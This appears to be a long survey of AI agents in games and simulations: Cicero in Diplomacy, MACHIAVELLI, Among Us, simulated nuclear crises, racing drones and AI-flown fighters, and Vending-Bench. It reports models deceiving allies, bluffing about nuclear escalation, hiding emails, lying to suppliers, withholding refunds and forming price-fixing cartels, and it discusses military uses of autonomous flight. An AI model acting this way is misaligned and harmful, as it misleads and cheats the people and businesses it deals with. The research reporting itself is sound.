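- **A false alliance.** Playing France, Cicero agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised to defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack.
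- **Broken agreements.** Cicero agreed with England to keep an area free of troops, then proposed to Germany that they attack England. In another game it broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia.
- **A personal lie.** After a ten-minute outage, a player asked where Cicero had been. It replied that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

The false alliance is the strongest example, because Cicero planned the attack before it made the promise. A change of mind can't explain it.

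Meta's description of the system suggests how such messages could get through. The planner produced Cicero's plans for the current turn, but its intents for later turns came from a model that imitated human players, who often lie. Messages also didn't always match the plan. In one test, experts judged 93% of unfiltered messages consistent with it, and in another, the filter for contradictions caught only 65% of the contradictory messages. Cicero's promise to England was about what it would do if an invasion happened, so the check on current orders may have missed it, though the transcript isn't enough to confirm this.

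The girlfriend message is a weaker example of strategic deception, because nothing in the planner dealt with girlfriends and the language model had probably just copied the kind of excuse people make. The message was still false, and it helped Cicero pass as human.

Both sides can be right by their own definitions. An agent can send messages that mostly match its current plan and still repeatedly betray its allies, because it can change the plan a minute later. Park and colleagues' definition is more useful to the person who left a border undefended. Their examples show that Cicero deceived people, but not how often.

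### Points against harm in MACHIAVELLI

Cicero's designers wanted it to be honest and to win. MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark released in 2023, measures how far such aims conflict. It consists of 134 text adventures in which an agent reads a scene and picks one of several actions. Labels record the points each action earns and whether it involves behavior such as deception, theft, killing or gaining power over others.

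In *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues measured the conflict again on ten of the games. They scaled the amount of harmful conduct so that an agent choosing at random scores 100.

| Agent | Share of available points | Ethical violations | Power-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 12.0% | 100 | 100 |
| Trained for points | 29.7% | 162 | 164 |
| Trained for points, with a penalty for harm | 27.7% | 106 | 106 |
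| Trained for points, then steered away from harm | 15.6% | 100 | 96 |
| LLaMA 2 7B (a small language model) | 12.8% | 104 | 101 |
| LLaMA 2 7B, told to act ethically | 12.4% | 97 | 99 |

Training for points alone more than doubled the score but raised violations by 62%. The penalty removed about nine-tenths of the extra violations while reducing points by only 7%. The steered agent improved slightly more on violations but lost nearly half its points.

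The steering method is itself dual-use. A separate classifier scores each action for harm, and the software blends its preferences with those of the game-playing agent:

π(*a*) = (1 − α) *P*agent(*a*) + α *P*classifier(*a*)

The steered agent in the table used α = 0.5. When Mujtaba and colleagues reversed the classifier's preference, they undid much of the earlier training against harm, and deception rose close to the level of the agent trained only for points. Anyone who can adjust the agent's choices this way can therefore make it more honest or more deceptive.

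Agents that deceive less in these games don't always behave better. Those that killed less tended to deceive more, probably because the milder alternative to violence in a scene is often a lie.

The LLaMA results are a poor guide to later models because that model scored barely better than chance. According to Park and colleagues, the original research found that GPT-4 tended to lie and behave unethically in other ways to get through the games. The benchmark is still in use, but its labels limit what it can show. *Just Ask Jev* (2026), which used it to test a detector of bad behaviour on a small Llama model, gives an example where taking an afternoon nap is labelled power-seeking but posing as a rich guest is not. Games between several models give a better picture of how newer systems behave.

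### Ordinary language models as players

Meta had to train Cicero specially for Diplomacy. By 2025, general-purpose models could play the full game, including negotiation, with only a text description of the board. In *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025), each model played France in 20 games against six copies of a small model, Devstral-Small. Larger models generally did better, though 6–14% of orders were invalid. A small model could finish a game for about $1.

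Duffy and colleagues also tested persuasion directly. They set up a position in which every other power regarded Turkey as an enemy, then told the model playing Turkey to win them over by a particular method, running 20 trials of each. Lies and sincere apologies worked markedly better than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness. The models being persuaded were all copies of Mistral-Small, so the ranking may reflect that model's weaknesses and may not hold for people.

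Being able to negotiate didn't always help. OpenAI's o3 beat Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points when players couldn't negotiate, but by a statistically insignificant 0.65 when they could. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3's good relationships made it reluctant to take territory from friends. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) found a similar drop in the performance of o1, an earlier OpenAI model, when negotiation was allowed. Both models are now old, but the results suggest that a strong planner isn't necessarily good at exploiting trust.

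Deception is a more fixed part of Among Us, where a few players are secretly Impostors who kill the others, called Crewmates. When someone finds a body, the survivors discuss who did it and vote to eject a suspect. The Crewmates win by finishing their tasks or ejecting every Impostor, and the Impostors win once there are as many of them as remaining Crewmates.

In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) ran 1,100 text-only games among copies of Llama 3.2, with four to eight players in each. The Impostors mostly hedged and gave vague answers, and rarely lied outright. They deceived more when other players pressured them, but this had no reliable link to winning. They won most games anyway, because hiding is easier than getting a majority to agree on a culprit. Llama 3.2 is a weak model by current standards, so the study provides little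 evidence of how well a frontier model would lie.

A text-only game also misses deception by action, such as an Impostor pretending to do a task. *Lies We Can See* (2026) introduced a version of Among Us inside Minecraft, where agents see the world as images and can mislead each other through actions as well as words.

### Simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) put models in charge of two fictional nuclear powers. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, declared a public signal and chose a private action, which didn't have to match the signal. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to full-scale nuclear war, and the software sometimes replaced a nuclear-level choice with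 a more extreme one to simulate an accident.

| Model | Signal matched action | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72–75% of turns | 86% of games | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72–75% of turns | 64% of games | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% of turns | 79% of games | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Full-scale nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and the other two cases were accidents that escalated moves by GPT-5.2.

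When the stakes were low, Claude's signals matched its actions 84% of the time. When it took actions in the middle of the scale, where nuclear use begins, it went further than it had announced 70% of the time. GPT-5.2's behavior changed most with the setting. It was restrained in games without a deadline but used tactical nuclear weapons in every game with one. A tester who saw only the open-ended games would have badly underestimated how far it would escalate. However, only certain scenarios had deadlines, so other differences between the scenarios may explain part of the change.

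Payne describes the models' deception as spontaneous. They chose it without being told to deceive, but the format encouraged it by asking for both a declared move, or signal, and an actual one. It is also unclear how much the signals deceived anybody. As Payne describes the procedure, opponents saw each signal only on the following turn, when they could also see the action. If so, a false signal couldn't mislead them about the move it accompanied, though it could shape what they expected later. In one of GPT-5.2's most dramatic attacks, the signal matched the chosen action, and an accident then made the attack larger.

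The scoring also favoured aggression, because territory shifted towards whichever side had escalated further. Human leaders have reasons to avoid nuclear war that a territory score leaves out. The games show that these models could reason about bluffing, reputation and an opponent's fears, but they are much weaker evidence that the models would recommend nuclear strikes to a real government.

### What the skill is good for

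The ability to work out what other people want and believe has many honest uses. A mediator needs it to find a deal that both sides will accept. An agent bargaining for a house buyer needs it to spot a seller's bluff, and must also keep the buyer's top price secret. A trainee negotiator could agree to practise against an agent that bluffs and breaks its word.

The skill can also protect people from deception. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) flagged proposals likely to be deceptive by reusing the part of Cicero that estimates how good a position is for each player. An estimate of how much someone would gain from a betrayal helps both the possible victim and the person planning it.

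Payne proposes using crisis games to explore how deterrence might fail, since models can play thousands of them, but it is hard to know when to believe the results. Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026), in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, argue that simulations of people can do harm by being misused or by being wrong. For instance, a model of a crowd could help officials plan an evacuation or help an attacker cause the most disruption. Simulations of nuclear crises are especially hard to check against reality because there have been so few real ones.

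Fraud is the most obvious harmful use. Park and colleagues warn of large-scale scams tailored to each victim, and of election tampering through impersonation and fake news. Human fraudsters already lie well, so the added risk comes largely from volume and cost. Software can keep up thousands of false friendships at once, far more than a person can, and drop the ones that fail. Models' persuasive skill may add to the risk. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) cites several studies in which models changed people's beliefs more effectively than human persuaders who had incentives to succeed.

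A ban on false statements would stop only some of these harms. A fraudster's agent could still mislead by choosing which truths to tell and when to stay silent, and the house buyer's agent needs some of the same freedom.

### What a lie in a game is evidence of

One can reasonably object that an agent's lies in a game like Diplomacy don't indicate how it will behave elsewhere. Diplomacy players accept broken promises as part of the game, just as poker players accept bluffing, and someone who bluffs at poker isn't especially likely to cheat a business partner.

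There is some evidence for this objection even within Among Us. *Telling FIBS* (2026) collected statements by seven models and found that they rarely lied as Crewmates, who have little reason to. The models could lie in that role, but the researchers had to instruct them to assert particular falsehoods to obtain 1,616 examples.

This is the difference between ability and disposition. Ability is what an agent can do when it tries, and disposition is what it tends to do in a given kind of situation. The chance that an agent successfully deceives someone is

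(probability that it tries) × (probability that it succeeds if it tries).

A game that rewards lying makes an agent more likely to try to deceive, so it mainly provides evidence about how likely the agent is to succeed when it tries. This matters for misuse, because a fraudster can tell the agent to lie, and only its safeguards would prevent it from complying. For misaligned action, the uncertainty is about whether the agent would try to deceive, and a game that assigns it the role of a liar reveals little about that.

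A game can also make a model look much weaker than it is if testers try only one prompt. When Duffy and colleagues rewrote their prompts to encourage attacks, Devstral-Small went from winning 3 games in 10 to winning 9.

Still, it goes too far to claim that lies in games are no evidence of disposition. Cicero's developers tried to make it honest, so its broken promises show that their training didn't fully produce the behaviour they wanted, which would be worrying in any setting. Unlike a poker player, an agent also has to infer from its input when the game is over, and it can be wrong or ignore the difference. Park and colleagues describe a case in which GPT-4 got a real person to solve an "I'm not a robot" test by pretending to have a vision disability. More recent agents have behaved dishonestly in business tasks and used fake identities on a real person, as later sections describe.

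Zaman and colleagues tested whether manipulation in one setting predicts it in another. They ran six models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, through 13,590 scenarios. The tasks included selling a product with known defects, arguing for a false claim in a debate and sorting someone's email. They ranked the models by how much each model manipulated in each of the first five tasks, then compared the rankings. The average correlation was 0.055, or almost none. The debate and sales rankings were negatively correlated (−0.54).

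This is good evidence against using a score from a single game to choose a trustworthy agent. It is weaker evidence that models have no general tendency to manipulate, because rankings of only six models are noisy and the tasks measured different things. The debate score measured how far the jurors' beliefs moved, which depends mostly on ability. The sales score counted false and misleading answers, which is closer to a measure of disposition. There is no particular reason to expect the most persuasive model in the debates to be the least honest in sales.

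The models also behaved differently depending on the circumstances of the task. In a bargaining task, five of the six models almost stopped lying when a penalty made lies unprofitable, which suggests they were responding to the payoff more than being honest. In the email task, the model received a hidden instruction saying that messages on a certain topic would count against its performance. Claude hid almost none of those messages, even when its instructions permitted manipulation, while Llama 3.3 hid most. When the instructions explicitly forbade treating the topic differently, Llama still hid about a fifth, and each of the other five models hid less than 6%.

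The email result is more relevant to how an agent would behave at work than a lie in Diplomacy is, because the model had a reason to deceive and clear instructions not to. But Zaman and colleagues didn't measure whether the models suspected a test, so even the models that followed the rule might behave differently with a real inbox.

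## Drones and fighter aircraft: skills learned in simulation and flown for real

DeepMind hopes that SIMA 2 will one day help to guide robots, but other researchers have already used agents trained in simulators to fly real aircraft. One agent won races against champion drone pilots in 2022, and others have flown a fighter jet in mock combat. Flight is a strict test of whether skills learned in simulation work in the real world, because failures are obvious, as when a drone hits a gate.

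The racing agents are small neural networks that don't use language. They turn measurements of the drone's position and movement into commands many times a second.

### Learning to fly in a simulator

*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes the policy that flies Swift, a racing drone from the University of Zurich. A policy is the function that turns the drone's observations into commands. Swift's policy takes in 31 numbers, covering the drone's estimated position, speed and orientation, the location of the next gate's four corners, and the previous command. It outputs four numbers, which set the total thrust and how fast the drone should rotate about each of its three axes.

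At first the policy's commands are close to random. After each step in the simulator, the drone receives a reward:

reward = λ₁(*d*ₜ₋₁ − *d*ₜ) + camera bonus − penalty for jerky commands − crash penalty

Here *d*ₜ is the distance to the next gate at step *t*, so the first term rewards getting closer, and λ₁ sets how much that counts. The camera bonus is largest when the camera points at the gate, because the drone needs to see gates to know where it is. A crash subtracts five points and ends the attempt. The training algorithm then changes the policy a little at a time, making actions more likely if they earned more reward than expected.

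A hundred simulated drones practised in parallel for a total of 100 million steps. This took 50 minutes on one workstation with a gaming graphics card. No real drone could practise this way, since it would break in the first few minutes.

### The sim-to-real gap and two cures

A policy trained only in simulation flies a real drone badly. Kaufmann and colleagues attribute this to two differences. The real drone doesn't move exactly as the simulated one does, partly because the airflow around it at high speed is hard to model. It also can't determine its position exactly, because its images blur and its position estimate drifts. Engineers call these differences the sim-to-real gap. Reinforcement learning can make the gap worse, since it rewards any behavior that works in the simulator, including behavior that depends on a mistake in the simulated physics.

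One cure is to vary the simulator's physics at random, which engineers call domain randomisation. If ξ stands for properties such as motor strength and drag, training looks for the policy π with the highest average reward *R* over many random draws of ξ:

maximise E[*R*(π, ξ)]

A policy that can fly with motors 40% weaker or stronger than the standard value will probably cope with the real motors, whose exact strength nobody knows. But a policy that has to work for every version of the drone may be too cautious for the real one.

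The other solution is to correct the simulator with real flight data. The Zurich team flew Swift around the track for about 50 seconds while a motion-capture system recorded its true position. They compared the real accelerations with the simulated ones and added the difference to the simulator's physics. They also compared the drone's estimates of its position with the motion-capture data and built a statistical model that generates similar errors. Swift then trained for another 20 million steps in the corrected simulator.

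Kaufmann and colleagues compared Swift in simulation with three other methods: a policy trained with no correction for the differences between simulation and reality, a policy trained with domain randomisation, and a traditional planner. All three completed the track under ideal conditions, but only Swift could finish a lap once the physics or the sensing became realistic. The comparison favoured Swift because it had flight data that the others lacked. The other methods got further when the team gave them the same data on sensing errors, but only Swift completed the track reliably.

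This result doesn't show that randomisation is useless, because the drone that won in Abu Dhabi three years later relied on it heavily.

### Swift against three champions

The races took place in June 2022 in a hangar near Zurich, on a track with seven gates and a 75-metre lap. The first drone to complete three laps won. The human pilots had a week to practise, and their drones matched Swift's in weight, shape and propulsion.

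| Opponent | Races | Won by Swift |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Vanover | 9 | 5 |
| Thomas Bitmatta | 7 | 4 |
| Marvin Schaepper | 9 | 6 |

Swift won 15 of the 25 races. This is only weak evidence that it was better than the human pilots, because a fair coin would land heads at least 15 times in 25 tosses about 21% of the time. Its speed is stronger evidence, since its fastest race beat the best human time by half a second and only two of its ten losses happened because it was slower. It lost the other eight because it hit a gate or its opponent.

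Swift had no information about its opponent, so it flew as fast as it could even when it was well ahead, whereas human pilots slow down in that position. Swift also had physical advantages, including a reaction time of 40 milliseconds compared with about 220 for expert pilots, although its camera refreshed only a quarter as often as theirs.

More seriously, Swift depended on the track looking as it did in training, so a change in lighting could make it fail. It raced using only its own sensors, but its developers needed a motion-capture system to prepare it, and a collapsed building or battlefield won't have one.

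### One camera in Abu Dhabi

In April 2025, the Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League (A2RL) held a competition that removed some of these advantages. The organisers supplied the drones, chose the track and banned external tracking. Each drone had one forward-facing camera and a motion sensor. Racers had to complete two laps of a course through 11 square gates, with openings 1.5 metres wide, in a hall 100 by 30 metres.

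The winner came from MAVLab, a laboratory at Delft University of Technology (TU Delft). *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede et al., 2026) describes the winning controller as a network with three layers of 64 neurons that sends commands straight to the motors 500 times a second. The network is small enough to run on the drone's flight-control chip. The team varied most of the simulator's physical properties by 40% or more during training. They also used real flight data, but mainly to correct their estimate of the camera's angle, which shifted after every crash or repair.

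The drone beat three former world champions in a knockout tournament. It finished in 17.18 seconds in the quarter-final and 16.59 in the semi-final, and neither opponent recorded a time. Neither racer recorded a time in the final. The drone was clearly faster than the humans, whose best time in any heat was 19.14 seconds, but avoiding crashes mattered as much as speed. At least two other teams' drones lost to humans in the quarter-finals without recording a time.

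Bahnam and colleagues also checked how well their simulator predicted real flights by running each of their policies 100 times in simulation with randomised physics. The average lap times closely matched those of the real flights, but the crash rates matched less well because the simulator left out errors in the drone's vision. A simulator can therefore predict an agent's speed accurately but not its safety.

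The policy that won the main time trial completed about 90% of its simulated runs but only five of its seven real flights. Seven flights are too few to show that it was less reliable in reality, but the team knows what caused both crashes. Hard turns pushed the motion sensor past its limit, and the drone lost track of its position. After the team programmed the drone to use predicted accelerations then, it completed all three remaining flights.

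The drone also coped with problems nobody had planned for. When a loose cable corrupted the camera's images, it still finished two laps with half of them damaged. But it could recognise only rectangular gates and could not detect other drones. In a separate race with four autonomous drones, it flew into one it was about to lap.

### Races in 2026

A human pilot won the rematch in January 2026. Technology Innovation Institute's TII Racing set the fastest autonomous lap at 12.032 seconds, ahead of TU Delft's team at 12.832, according to Bernama's *A2RL Drone Championship Pits Human Skill Against AI*. The South Korean pilot MinChan Kim then beat TII Racing's drone in a best-of-nine final. He waited for the drone to make a mistake and then took advantage of it, according to Dajani (2026) in *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*. A format with more races gives a person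 time to learn an opponent's habits and puts an unreliable drone at a disadvantage.

Nine months after its collision in a multi-drone event, TU Delft's team won the multi-drone title, according to DroneLife's *A2RL Drone Championship Tests Autonomous Racing Performance* (2026). The skill is also spreading. Brejlová's *Z tisíců týmů až mezi deset nejlepších* describes an American contest in November 2026 that drew thousands of teams, all using identical drones with one camera and no satellite positioning.

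Autonomous racing drones have become much faster over the decade. Bahnam and colleagues report that the top speed at the first autonomous drone race, in 2016, was 0.6 metres per second, which is slower than walking. Their own drone reached 28.2 metres per second, or about 100 kilometres per hour. The tracks differed, but not by nearly enough to explain a 47-fold increase.

### From a simulated dogfight to a real one

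DARPA, the US military's research agency, took a similar approach with fighter jets. In August 2020, its AlphaDogfight Trials matched eight companies' agents against each other in simulated F-16s. The agents fought dogfights, which are close combat where the pilots can see each other and each tries to get behind the other. The winning agent, from a small contractor called Heron Systems, then beat an experienced human pilot 5–0.

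The conditions helped the agent a lot. It had perfect information about both aircraft, which never happens in real combat (Aviation Today, 2020), and the fights used only guns. The agent also didn't have to follow Air Force training rules, which tell pilots not to pass within 500 feet of another aircraft, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial*. Banger survived longer each round as he adapted, but he never hit the agent. DARPA's programme manager, Daniel Javorsek, told Fortune (2020) that pilots "never trust anything that's in simulation and modeling alone".

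In December 2022, agents from four developers flew a real aircraft for the first time, with a safety pilot aboard. The aircraft was the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 that can imitate other aircraft. According to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), the opponents and weapons were simulated. The team found no major problems, but the aircraft behaved somewhat differently from the simulation.

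In September 2023, the X-62A flew against a real F-16 with a human pilot. The team began with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to head-on passes, in which the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the safety pilots never had to switch off the AI during the dogfights. These flights are evidence that an agent can fight safely near another aircraft, but Kohler gives no score that would show whether it can beat a human pilot.

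The test flights also don't show that an agent can move from simulation to real flight unaided. Over 21 flights, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of software, and The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* describes the team reprogramming the agents almost daily. The aircraft also had built-in limits to keep it from hitting the ground or other aircraft. With these limits in place, the agents broke none of the training rules, whereas the 2020 agent had gained an advantage by ignoring them. At the time, neither civil nor military authorities had a way to certify machine-learned software for flight-critical systems.

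### Air combat tests in 2026

By 2026, the tests had moved on to real sensors and ordinary aircraft. In April, agents on the X-62A used an infrared sensor to find and intercept other aircraft. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports 27 autonomous intercepts in eight flights. This addresses part of the objection to the 2020 result, because the agents had to work from live sensor data instead of perfect information. However, reaching an aircraft is much easier than identifying whose it is or fighting one that is trying to escape.

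In July, DARPA (2026) announced that an agent had flown a standard F-16 fitted with a control kit. A pilot in the cockpit can switch between human and AI control. The next stage is combat beyond visual range between groups of aircraft, where pilots rely on sensors and missiles. In September, Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* described mock dogfights by AI systems as routine and long-range combat as the next step. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), agents had flown one-on-one, long-range engagements on the X-62A in 2022, but against a simulated opponent.

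The published accounts of these tests don't describe an agent firing a live weapon, flying the fighter without a pilot aboard or facing an enemy who is jamming its sensors, all of which matter in war. DARPA's James Valpiani said in the July announcement that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI would perform and how far people could trust it. That seems right, even though agents can already fly the jet.

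The US Air Force is already funding autonomous aircraft for operational use. In June it gave Anduril and General Atomics contracts to build its first drone wingmen, uncrewed jets that fly alongside piloted ones, and six other companies are competing to write their autonomy software, according to Novelly (2026), *Anduril, General Atomics get Air Force contracts to build first drone wingmen*. The Air Force also wanted three research proposals for the X-62A for 2027 and 2028 and received more than 30, according to InternetUA (2026), *Американський винищувач із ШІ готують до нових випробувань*.

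### Civilian uses and military ones

Fast autonomous flight has peaceful uses. University of Zurich's *Drone race* gives the example of a rescue drone searching a burning building, where a few minutes can matter. In Tech Briefs' *Champion-Level Drone Racing Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Swift's developers also suggest inspecting and mapping industrial sites. Bahnam and colleagues point out that autonomous drones usually fly too slowly to make the best use of their batteries, so a drone that can safely fly faster could cover more ground per charge. The same control method might help robot vacuum cleaners run more smoothly and efficiently, or help operate large dockside cranes, according to 张 (2026), in *荷兰一款AI控制无人机时速达百公里*.

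Air combat research could make civilian flying safer too. The X-62A and delivery drones both need software that reliably avoids other aircraft and the ground. In April 2026, the X-62A team also tested rules that keep an autonomous aircraft within limits set by its operator (Kohler, *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*). A civil aviation authority would want similar rules.

Whether military use counts as misuse depends on the developer. Military use is the intended purpose for DARPA and for Shield AI, which bought Heron Systems. Brandon Tseng, Shield AI's co-founder, told The War Zone that its fighter agent wins 99.9% of engagements, though he didn't specify the opponents or the conditions. Bahnam and colleagues write that their drone's speed suggests offensive and defensive military uses. They "hope and expect" the main uses to be civilian, but they can't control what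 readers do with the published work.

The civilian and military sides of the field overlap. Lockheed Martin, the arms manufacturer, helped run the 2019 racing series that TU Delft's team won, and the January 2026 races took place during an exhibition of unmanned systems. Drone racing also draws on space research. The approach behind TU Delft's controller was originally a way to land spacecraft, and ESA (2025) traces the work to its own research laboratory.

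### Export controls and rules on autonomous weapons

Export controls depend mostly on what a product can do and who it is for, not on how its software learned to fly. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which about forty countries coordinate their control lists, covers drones that can fly out of the operator's sight for at least an hour, or for at least 30 minutes if they can also take off in strong gusts. A racing drone can fly for only a few minutes on a battery, so it falls outside these limits however well it flies.

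Software made specially for a listed drone or a military aircraft can also need a licence, so the agents that flew the F-16 are in a very different legal position from Swift, even if the training methods are similar. American and European rules generally exempt openly published software and research. Kaufmann and colleagues published their reward function, network size and training settings, so export controls are unlikely to keep that method from anyone now. The controls have more effect on finished military software, sensors and complete aircraft.

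No treaty in force deals specifically with autonomous weapons. In December 2024, 166 countries voted for a non-binding United Nations resolution to continue talks on them. The laws of war still apply, so whoever launches an attack must distinguish combatants from civilians, even if software flies the aircraft.

The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, updated in 2023, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by a person. The directive requires that people be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but not that a person approve every shot. It also requires realistic testing and, in most cases, approval by senior officials before development and again before deployment.

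A policy that only flies doesn't meet this definition, even if it trained in simulated dogfights. The rules apply once someone connects it to a weapon and to software that chooses targets. The directive also calls for new tests after a system changes, which would be hard to combine with the X-62A programme's almost daily reprogramming.

### What a weapon could take from a racing drone

The flying skill transfers best to other uses. A policy that steers around obstacles at 100 kilometres per hour can run on a cheap chip, and would be as useful for chasing a vehicle as for racing. Training it is also cheap. Swift's crash rate would matter less to an attacker who doesn't expect to get the drone back than to a rescuer.

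The resistance to jamming of TU Delft's drone would carry over only in part to a battlefield. The drone uses no satellite positioning and does all its computing on board, so an enemy could not stop it by blocking satellite signals or cutting a radio link. Jamming the radio link is a common defence against drones with human pilots. But the drone locates itself by comparing the gates it sees with a map of the course. When it lost its camera images in one flight, it flew more than 25 metres, passed through one gate and crashed into the next. A battlefield has no such map, and an enemy can add smoke, decoys and camouflage.

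Target identification hardly transfers. A racing gate is a large square of known size that stays in a known place and looks like nothing else in the hall, whereas a military target moves, hides and may resemble a civilian vehicle. A simulator can automatically score a policy for flying through a gate. To score it for attacking the right people, somebody must first specify who those people are in every situation, and the simulator may not include the cases that matter most.

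Rules of engagement, which set out when forces may attack, have even less in common with anything in a race. They can depend on orders, on what a commander knows or on whether someone is surrendering. The limits on the X-62A show that engineers can impose fixed boundaries on a learned policy, such as a minimum distance from another aircraft, but they can't reduce a judgment about surrender to a distance.

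The marginal risk from racing research therefore depends on what an attacker lacks. Both sides in Ukraine already use large numbers of small, human-piloted drones as weapons, so a force with trained pilots and working radio links would gain little from a faster policy. A force that has drones but few pilots, or whose enemy jams its links, would gain more, though it would still have to find the target. Rescue teams have a similar problem, since a drone in a burning building has to recognise a person through smoke in unmapped rooms. Research on that problem would probably help both rescuers and attackers more than further improvements in lap time.

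## Vending machines: a simulated business and a real one

An agent that runs a business has to keep its plans and accounts in order for months, whereas one that flies a racing drone makes its decisions in milliseconds. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, has had them run vending machines in a simulation and in real offices, which allows a fairly direct comparison.

*Vending-Bench* (2025) introduced the first simulation as a test of long-term coherence, the ability to keep working sensibly over a long period. Each step in running a vending machine is easy, but the agents often performed worse as the simulated months passed. The paper also describes acquiring capital and managing resources as abilities with dual-use potential.

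### A simulated year of trading

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, in which an agent starts with $500 and a vending machine in San Francisco. The agent searches for suppliers, emails them to bargain and place orders, moves deliveries from storage to the machine and sets prices. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. The machine's location costs $2 a day, so an agent that sold nothing would run out of money after 250 days. The score is the bank balance after a simulated year, which usually takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

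Andon Labs made the second version of the simulation messier after running real machines. Some suppliers overcharge or try to change the terms of a deal, deliveries arrive late, trusted suppliers go out of business, and customers demand refunds. In a competitive version called the Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and can email each other.

The prompts strongly emphasise profit. The single-player prompt states that the agent will be "judged solely on your bank account balance", and one version included an instruction to "do whatever it takes" to maximise it. In Arena games with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the prompt also included a threat to shut down agents that earned too little, according to the profile *Andon Labs*. None of these phrases is an instruction to do anything illegal, but an agent gains no points for honesty.

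### Higher scores, and how the agents got them

In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 finished the simulated year with an average of $8,017, compared with $5,478 for Gemini 3 and $3,591 for GPT-5.2, according to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*. By September, GPT-6 Astra had nearly doubled the best score, to $15,515. xAI's Grok models improved even faster, from $35 for Grok 4.3 to $10,537 for Grok 4.7.

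According to Epoch AI, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 a year, four times Astra's result. Small differences between models mean little because each score averages only five or six runs. Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182, plus or minus about $2,100, so it may be no better than Opus 4.7, which averaged $10,937.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) and the company's earlier posts describe how the agents behaved as well as how much they earned:

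| Model | Average final balance | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted real prices to suppliers and never accepted an offer to fix prices |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,017 | Lied to suppliers, withheld refunds and organised a cartel |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected collusion |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments and refused most refunds |
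| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented quotes and proposed or joined cartels in all six Arena games |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it hadn't paid for |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |

Opus 4.6 was an early example of a model that scored high while acting dishonestly. It agreed to refund a customer who had bought an expired Snickers bar, then decided that "every dollar matters" and didn't pay. It also told a supplier that it was a loyal customer that bought more than 500 units a month exclusively from that supplier. It was also buying from competitors, but the claim got it a 40% price cut, according to Claude World.

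Models often misremember prices, so an untrue figure isn't necessarily a lie. Andon Labs counts it as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model was working from, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up. In one very clear case, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had really paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged the resulting amounts. In another, its supplier refused to give it a discount, so it told a competing supplier that it was already paying the discounted prices, and the competitor matched them.

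Lying therefore worked in individual negotiations, but it wasn't necessary for a high score. Astra earned the most without it. Claude Fable 5 lied and fixed prices but still earned less than Opus 4.7. Withholding refunds seems to have contributed little even for Opus 4.6, which said this saved "hundreds of dollars" in a year when it made about $7,500. The agents with the best results generally worked at a steady rate all year and got good prices, either by bargaining persistently or by finding better suppliers.

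General ability doesn't guarantee a good result either. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 ranked only 12th, although it had done well on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), it remembered the paper about the benchmark and spent the year suspecting traps. When a supplier closed, it assumed the testers had arranged this. It bargained weakly, and it missed out on wholesale prices because it placed only small orders. Its suspicions were partly correct, since the simulation does include dishonest suppliers and sudden closures. Its low score may therefore reflect how it handles tests more than how well it would run a shop.

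### Cartels

In an Arena game from July 2026, Claude Opus 5 competed with GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) describes how a price-fixing cartel, an agreement between competitors to keep prices up, formed and collapsed.

The agents knew that their rivals were AI models but saw only human pseudonyms for them. They could also write to "management", which sent the same noncommittal reply to every message and never stepped in. Each agent was paying $1.50 for a bottle of water when GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that none of them sell it for less than $2.15. After the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14, and Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. When Opus 5 matched the lower price, Sol asked management to fine or disqualify it.

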